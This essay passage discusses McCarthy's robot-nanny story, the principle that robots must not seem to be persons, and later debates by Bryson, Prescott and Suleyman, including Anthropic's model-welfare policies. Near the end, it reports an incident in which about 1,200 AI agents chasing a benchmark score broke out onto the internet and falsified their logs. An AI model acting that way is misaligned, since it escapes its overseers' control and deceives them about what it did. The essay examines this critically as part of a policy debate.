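The opponents were right about the danger but partly wrong about how it would arise. The committee discussed whether other robots would repeat R781's behavior, which a higher c221 would have prevented. The danger came instead from people who saw a robot being good with a baby and wanted one. A higher c221 could have prevented this only if R781 had let Travis die before anyone heard of him. The League's particular worry about Travis does not seem to come true. He and his three siblings "survived the educational system", and the story mentions no movement.

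It doesn't follow that R781 should have let Travis die. A child who prefers the nanny loses something, and so do the parents, but Travis would have lost his life. It is harder to weigh one death against a milder harm to a great many families, and neither McCarthy nor R781 attempts to do so in the story. R781 reasons only about one baby and what he will believe, and doesn't consider what the public might learn from watching. A robot that did consider this might have let Travis die to protect family life in general, but it would then have been making social policy on its own authority. McCarthy has people make that decision instead, first for one baby and then for everyone's. On this reading, the story supports the rule but also supports letting a robot break it to save a life, and people should expect to deal with the effects of having seen it do so.

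These measures only partly deal with the problems. The nannies' severity is a weaker version of R781's repellent design. Parents also receive advice on how to compete for their children's love, which the narrator says "sometimes worked". Matching each nanny's niceness to the parents' works more often, but it works best in families where the parents are already kind, because a child with a mother like Eliza before her rehabilitation would get the coldest nanny.

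## How the story has been read, and the dispute over its central rule

In 2014, three years after McCarthy's death, Daniel H. Wilson and John Joseph Adams reprinted the story in *Robot Uprisings*, an anthology of seventeen stories about artificial intelligence in revolt. It was an odd choice, because McCarthy's story ends fairly well for the humans. The baby lives, the mother recovers, and no robot hurts anyone. Adams's page for the book describes a future in which people survive only by outwitting their rebellious machines, and quotes a Kirkus review saying the contributors agree only that "things don't end well for Homo sapiens". The page also advertises "a rare story" by the father of artificial intelligence, although McCarthy's story had been free to read online for about ten years.

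R781 doesn't rebel. It comes closest when Eliza orders it out of the apartment and it objects that the baby, Travis, will probably die if the robot leaves. She then tells it to take the baby too, and it answers "Yes, mistress" and goes. Even when it refuses to hand Travis to the police, it is obeying Eliza.

Reviewers gave the story a sentence at most. The Publishers Weekly review, *Robot Uprisings* (2014), listed it among the comic pieces and described a household robot that "illegally attempts to 'love' a child". The Washington Independent Review of Books review, also titled *Robot Uprisings*, described R781 as finding "enough holes in its programming" to simulate love. The law in the story binds manufacturers, and R781 was following its program, so both descriptions are mistaken in making it sound like a rule-breaker.

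### Donahue's reading

Little criticism of the story seems to have been published. The most detailed reading is probably Donahue's, which is about seven pages of a dissertation of more than three hundred. It appears in a chapter that treats AI research itself as a kind of speculative fiction.

Donahue compares the story to those in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*. Asimov's robots must not harm humans, must obey them, and must protect themselves, and each of these laws overrides the ones after it. The plots come from situations in which the laws conflict and the robot does something strange. McCarthy's metal spider with a doll's face fits this description well. But Asimov's First Law also forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A robot under that law would have had to get help for Travis, whatever Eliza had ordered and whatever the privacy lobby wanted, which would have removed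 the conflict that drives the story. The programs of McCarthy's robots forbid them to injure people, but treat failing to save someone as only one harm to weigh against others. This is more flexible than Asimov's ranking but also more dangerous, because anyone who can get a large enough number into the program can make the robot value something else above a baby's life.

Donahue argues more broadly that fiction let McCarthy do part of the work that scientific papers leave out. The 1958 paper on the Advice Taker doesn't say who is traveling to the airport, or why they would need a program to tell them to take the car. To write the story, McCarthy had to invent an owner, a legislature and a public. Donahue finds it slightly easier to imagine somebody building the Advice Taker than using it, but easier to imagine somebody using R781 than building it.

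A small search of the research literature supports this. Donahue looked for the word "motherese" in a collection of computational linguistics papers and found it eight times. Each time, the researchers were studying how children learn language in the hope of teaching machines the same way. None studied how a machine might *speak* motherese, because none had imagined that a robot would need to. The sample is small, but it is a good example of a question that goes unasked until someone describes a household where it matters.

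McCarthy's 1995 paper has a section on robot emotions, so Donahue goes too far in suggesting that McCarthy never discussed feelings in his scientific work and that fiction also gave him the freedom to do so. The story adds the people who would get in the way of a sensible policy, such as privacy lobbyists, lawyers, and parents who want a robot nanny anyway.

Fiction also let McCarthy skip the hardest piece of engineering. R781 goes from "love Travis" to "simulate loving Travis" in one line of its diary, and Travis's life depends on that step. Donahue points out that McCarthy never managed to make such a step precise in his AI research.

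The most debatable part of the reading concerns love. According to Donahue, the story defines love as "the performance of loving actions", whatever the robot may or may not experience. Donahue reasons that if bits in a machine's memory can amount to knowledge, then a display of attachment to one individual could amount to love.

Donahue's reading is partly right, since the computer scientists in the story never ask whether a robot programmed to love would feel anything. But if performance were enough for love, they would have no grounds for correcting the professor of humanities. R781's care for Travis is love by Donahue's definition, but the computer scientists say it is not, because of what R781 would do with a different baby. Donahue could amend the definition to include how someone would act in situations that never arise. That would fit the story, but love would no longer be a performance,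 because nobody watching R781 with Travis could see how it would treat another baby. Donahue remarks that professors of humanities are often straw men in McCarthy's writing, but this one raises a question that is hard to answer with Donahue's definition.

### Bryson's servants

Several people have proposed something like the not-a-person principle for real machines, apparently without knowing the story. The closest proposal is by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson. *Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson, 2010) uses "slaves" to mean servants that people own. One of its four main claims is that "It would be wrong to let people think that their robots are persons", which is almost the wording of McCarthy's law. Bryson does not cite McCarthy, so the similarity shows only that two AI researchers reached a similar conclusion.

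McCarthy was worried about children and about complicating human society with a new class of quasi-persons, whereas Bryson is mainly worried about people wasting attention and evading responsibility. She argues that people have limited time for social relationships, and that a robot is a tempting substitute for a friend because it is predictable and its owner can switch it off. She concedes that there are exceptions, since isolated elderly people, for instance, are healthier with a dog, and some people might similarly benefit from becoming too involved with a robot.

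Her argument about responsibility is that if people come to think a robot makes its own decisions, the institutions that own it can blame it for what goes wrong. She compares this to blaming the privates at Abu Ghraib and ignoring the chain of command above them. A milder example is the unstaffed railway station, which works well until a train misses its stop at six on a Sunday morning and nobody is there to apologize or call a taxi. The society in McCarthy's story handles responsibility rather well, since Eliza's lawyer sues Robot Central and nobody proposes to put R781 on trial.

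Bryson also argues that builders have a duty to make robots to which owners owe nothing. A robot's memories should be continuously backed up elsewhere and its body should be mass-produced, so that nobody would hesitate between saving a person and saving a robot from a fire. In a March 2016 addition to her blog post *clones should not be slaves* (Bryson, 2015), she summarizes her reasoning. People should not own beings that have moral claims on them, but in practice they will own whatever they manufacture, so they should not manufacture such beings. The second step is the weakest, because a legislature could free a manufactured being, but she presents it as a political and economic reality, not a law of nature. McCarthy had reached the same conclusion in 1983.

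McCarthy jokes about replaceability in the story. After the lawsuit, Eliza and her lawyer demand a new robot. Robot Central points out that a new one would have the same program, but eventually gives in and sends her a robot of a different color. Eliza has no affection for R781, but she still treats it as an individual and holds a grudge against it. Mass production and backups would make Bryson's robots replaceable, but their owners might not see them that way.

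Bryson is also much less strict than McCarthy's Congress, preferring to tell the public what robots are and trust most people to remember it. She advises against humanlike bodies where builders can avoid them, and wants owners to have access to the program as well as to the friendly interface. But she doesn't mind if people name their robots or pet them. She imagines a household system with a separate personality for each member of the family, and lists minding and tutoring children among the likely early uses, whereas the law in the story bans robots from talking to young children at all.

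### A principle against deception

Bryson was in the group that met in September 2010, at an event run by two British research councils, to write rules for people who design, sell and use robots. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) reprints the group's five principles with a commentary, and cites Asimov but not McCarthy. The principles are guidance, not law, though a British standard on robot ethics has incorporated them. The group rejected Asimov's laws as a model partly because they instruct robots as if robots were people, when laws should address the humans who build and use robots. McCarthy's not-a-person principle was already a rule for humans, as the group wanted.

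Their fourth principle says that robots should not have a deceptive design that exploits vulnerable users, and that their "machine nature should be transparent". In the commentary, the group allows a robot to give an impression of intelligence and welcomes robot toys as company for people who can't keep a pet. But it worries that once an owner is attached to a toy, the manufacturer could claim that the toy has needs and charge for them. It therefore proposes a guaranteed way to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, perhaps through a bar code on the robot or a public register. The group found this principle the hardest of the five to word.

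The principle is hard to apply to R781. Travis is about as vulnerable as a user can be, and R781 deceives him, but it does so to keep him alive and gains nothing from him. R781 complies if the principle forbids only exploitation, but not if every user must also be able to tell what the robot is, since a bar code would not help a 23-month-old do that.

The British principle is much weaker than McCarthy's, as the child-care robots at the end of the story show. A child could know that its nanny was a machine and still prefer it to its parents. The opponents' fear would then have come true without anyone deceiving or exploiting the child.

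### Prescott's objection

Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, doubts that transparency would work even for adults. Tony Prescott is a robotics researcher in Sheffield and, as he discloses, a director of a company that develops companion robots. He does not discuss McCarthy. His complaint about the British principles is that they run together what a robot is and what people take it to be. Separating these gives four cases:

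| | People see just a tool | People see more than a tool |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is just a tool | The case the British principles address, with deceptive design as the danger | People value the bond, or believe that the robot can suffer |
| The robot has significant mental capacities | A machine might suffer without anybody noticing | People live alongside a new kind of being |

McCarthy's lawmakers want to keep everyone in the top left. By the end of the story, much of the public has moved to the top right, including the children with nannies and the donors who want R781 to have a personality.

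Prescott has some evidence that real people would also come to treat a robot as more than a machine. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of simple geometric shapes moving, and the viewers described the shapes as "animated beings, chiefly persons". Owners of the Tamagotchi, a digital pet on a tiny screen, felt a compelling urge to look after it. Some Japanese owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, mourned when theirs stopped working. Bryson reports that when she worked on a humanoid robot in the mid-1990s, well-educated colleagues told her, without being asked, that unplugging it would be unethical, even though it did not function at all.

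The film is good evidence that people need little prompting to see intentions in a shape, but seeing intentions in it is very different from loving it. The Tamagotchi and Aibo are better evidence about attachment, but both imitate pets. None of these machines was designed to be ugly. Prescott's objection therefore weakens the British principle more than McCarthy's, because the British principle relies on people knowing what a robot is, while McCarthy's also relies on their disliking it. Whether people would still dislike a useful robot after living with it for years is a separate question. In the story, most people soon get used to the spider.

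Prescott also points out that someone watching the film can respond with real emotion while knowing that it is a cartoon, much as a theater audience does. If so, people can become attached to a machine without believing that it is a person. The penalty of 0.900 in R781's diary applies only to that belief, and the printed lines include no value for attachment, which the opponents feared and the nannies eventually cause.

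The bottom left of the table is more troubling for McCarthy. Prescott cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning that people could build robots that suffer without realizing it. A law requiring every robot to look and sound as if it has no feelings would make that mistake harder to notice. McCarthy could answer that his robots contain no machinery for suffering, but Sloman's argument about unplanned emotions casts doubt on whether engineers would know that.

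### Suleyman and Anthropic

A chatbot has no body to make ugly, so McCarthy's rule can only be applied to what it says. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposed this in August 2025 in an essay whose title nearly states the rule, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (Suleyman, 2025). The essay warns of AI that merely seems conscious. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, Suleyman asks for AI that always presents itself as AI and minimizes "markers of consciousness". He says it should not claim to feel shame or jealousy, or arouse people's empathy by saying that it suffers or wants to live independently.

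Suleyman's reasons in 2025 were very close to those of McCarthy's Congress, though nothing suggests that he took them from the story. He feared, in the newspaper column *Seemingly conscious AI is coming* (Suleyman, 2025), that people would believe in conscious AI so strongly that they would campaign for its rights and even its citizenship. He wrote that the question of whether AI could really be conscious was a distraction, because the illusion would do the damage in the near term. McCarthy's narrator also sees the problem as lying in people rather than in the robots.

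A year later, in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) objected to the way the AI company Anthropic trains its model, Claude. In January 2026 Anthropic had published a constitution for Claude, a document it uses in training. In it, the company says it is unsure whether Claude is a "moral patient", a being whose interests count morally. Suleyman stated outright this time that AIs are not conscious, and argued that consciousness probably requires a living body. He also called Anthropic's approach circular, because a model that learns from a text about its uncertain moral status will repeat the uncertainty, and its makers can't then treat what it says as evidence.

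That argument is sound, but it also applies to denials. A model trained to deny having feelings would deny them whether or not it had any. The same is true of R781, whose programmers decided how it would answer questions on television. Its statement that it has no wants is believable in the story because Robot Central has downloaded its memory and can read its reasoning. Nobody can inspect a large language model and find its wants written out in sentences like those in R781's diary.

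Suleyman's main fear is loss of control. He describes an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents, instructed to maximize their score on a benchmark, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, broke out onto the internet and falsified their logs. He asks readers to imagine the same agents believing that humans had imprisoned them unfairly. By his own account, though, the agents did all this in pursuit of a score. The incident therefore shows that machines can be dangerous without believing they have rights, but not how much worse such a belief would make them. The worry in McCarthy's law is that humans would run a robots' rights movement, while Suleyman thinks the machines might also join it.

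Three weeks later, Anthropic went further in the direction Suleyman dislikes. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on October 8 and in force since November 12, includes a rule on abusive behavior toward its models. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, reports that the rule covers "sustained and needless" cruelty with no discernible purpose, and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. It would probably not apply to Eliza, whose one kick and a great deal of swearing look like ordinary frustration. Anthropic enforces the rule with a tool from August 2025 that lets Claude end a conversation as a last resort, though not when the user may be at risk of harming themselves or others. Goa also cites two estimates of the chance that Claude is conscious: 15 to 20 percent from the model itself, according to a company document,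 and 15 percent from the researcher Kyle Fish in 2025. Suleyman's charge of circularity applies to the model's estimate but not to Fish's.

Bryson had already answered the case for caution in 2010, in a reply to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. By her account, Dennett held that people should err on the side of generosity, because trivializing a being that can feel is too serious a mistake to risk. She replied that generosity also does harm, by misplacing attention and responsibility. Which side is right depends partly on how likely it is that the machine can feel, and her own solution is to build only machines that certainly can't. That is a reasonable demand for a household robot with a program like R781's, but a harder one for a company that says it does not know what it has built. Suleyman does not accept the uncertainty. On December 1, 2026, EconoTimes reported in *Microsoft's Suleyman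 Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* that he would oppose any comparable measures at Microsoft for as long as he held his post.
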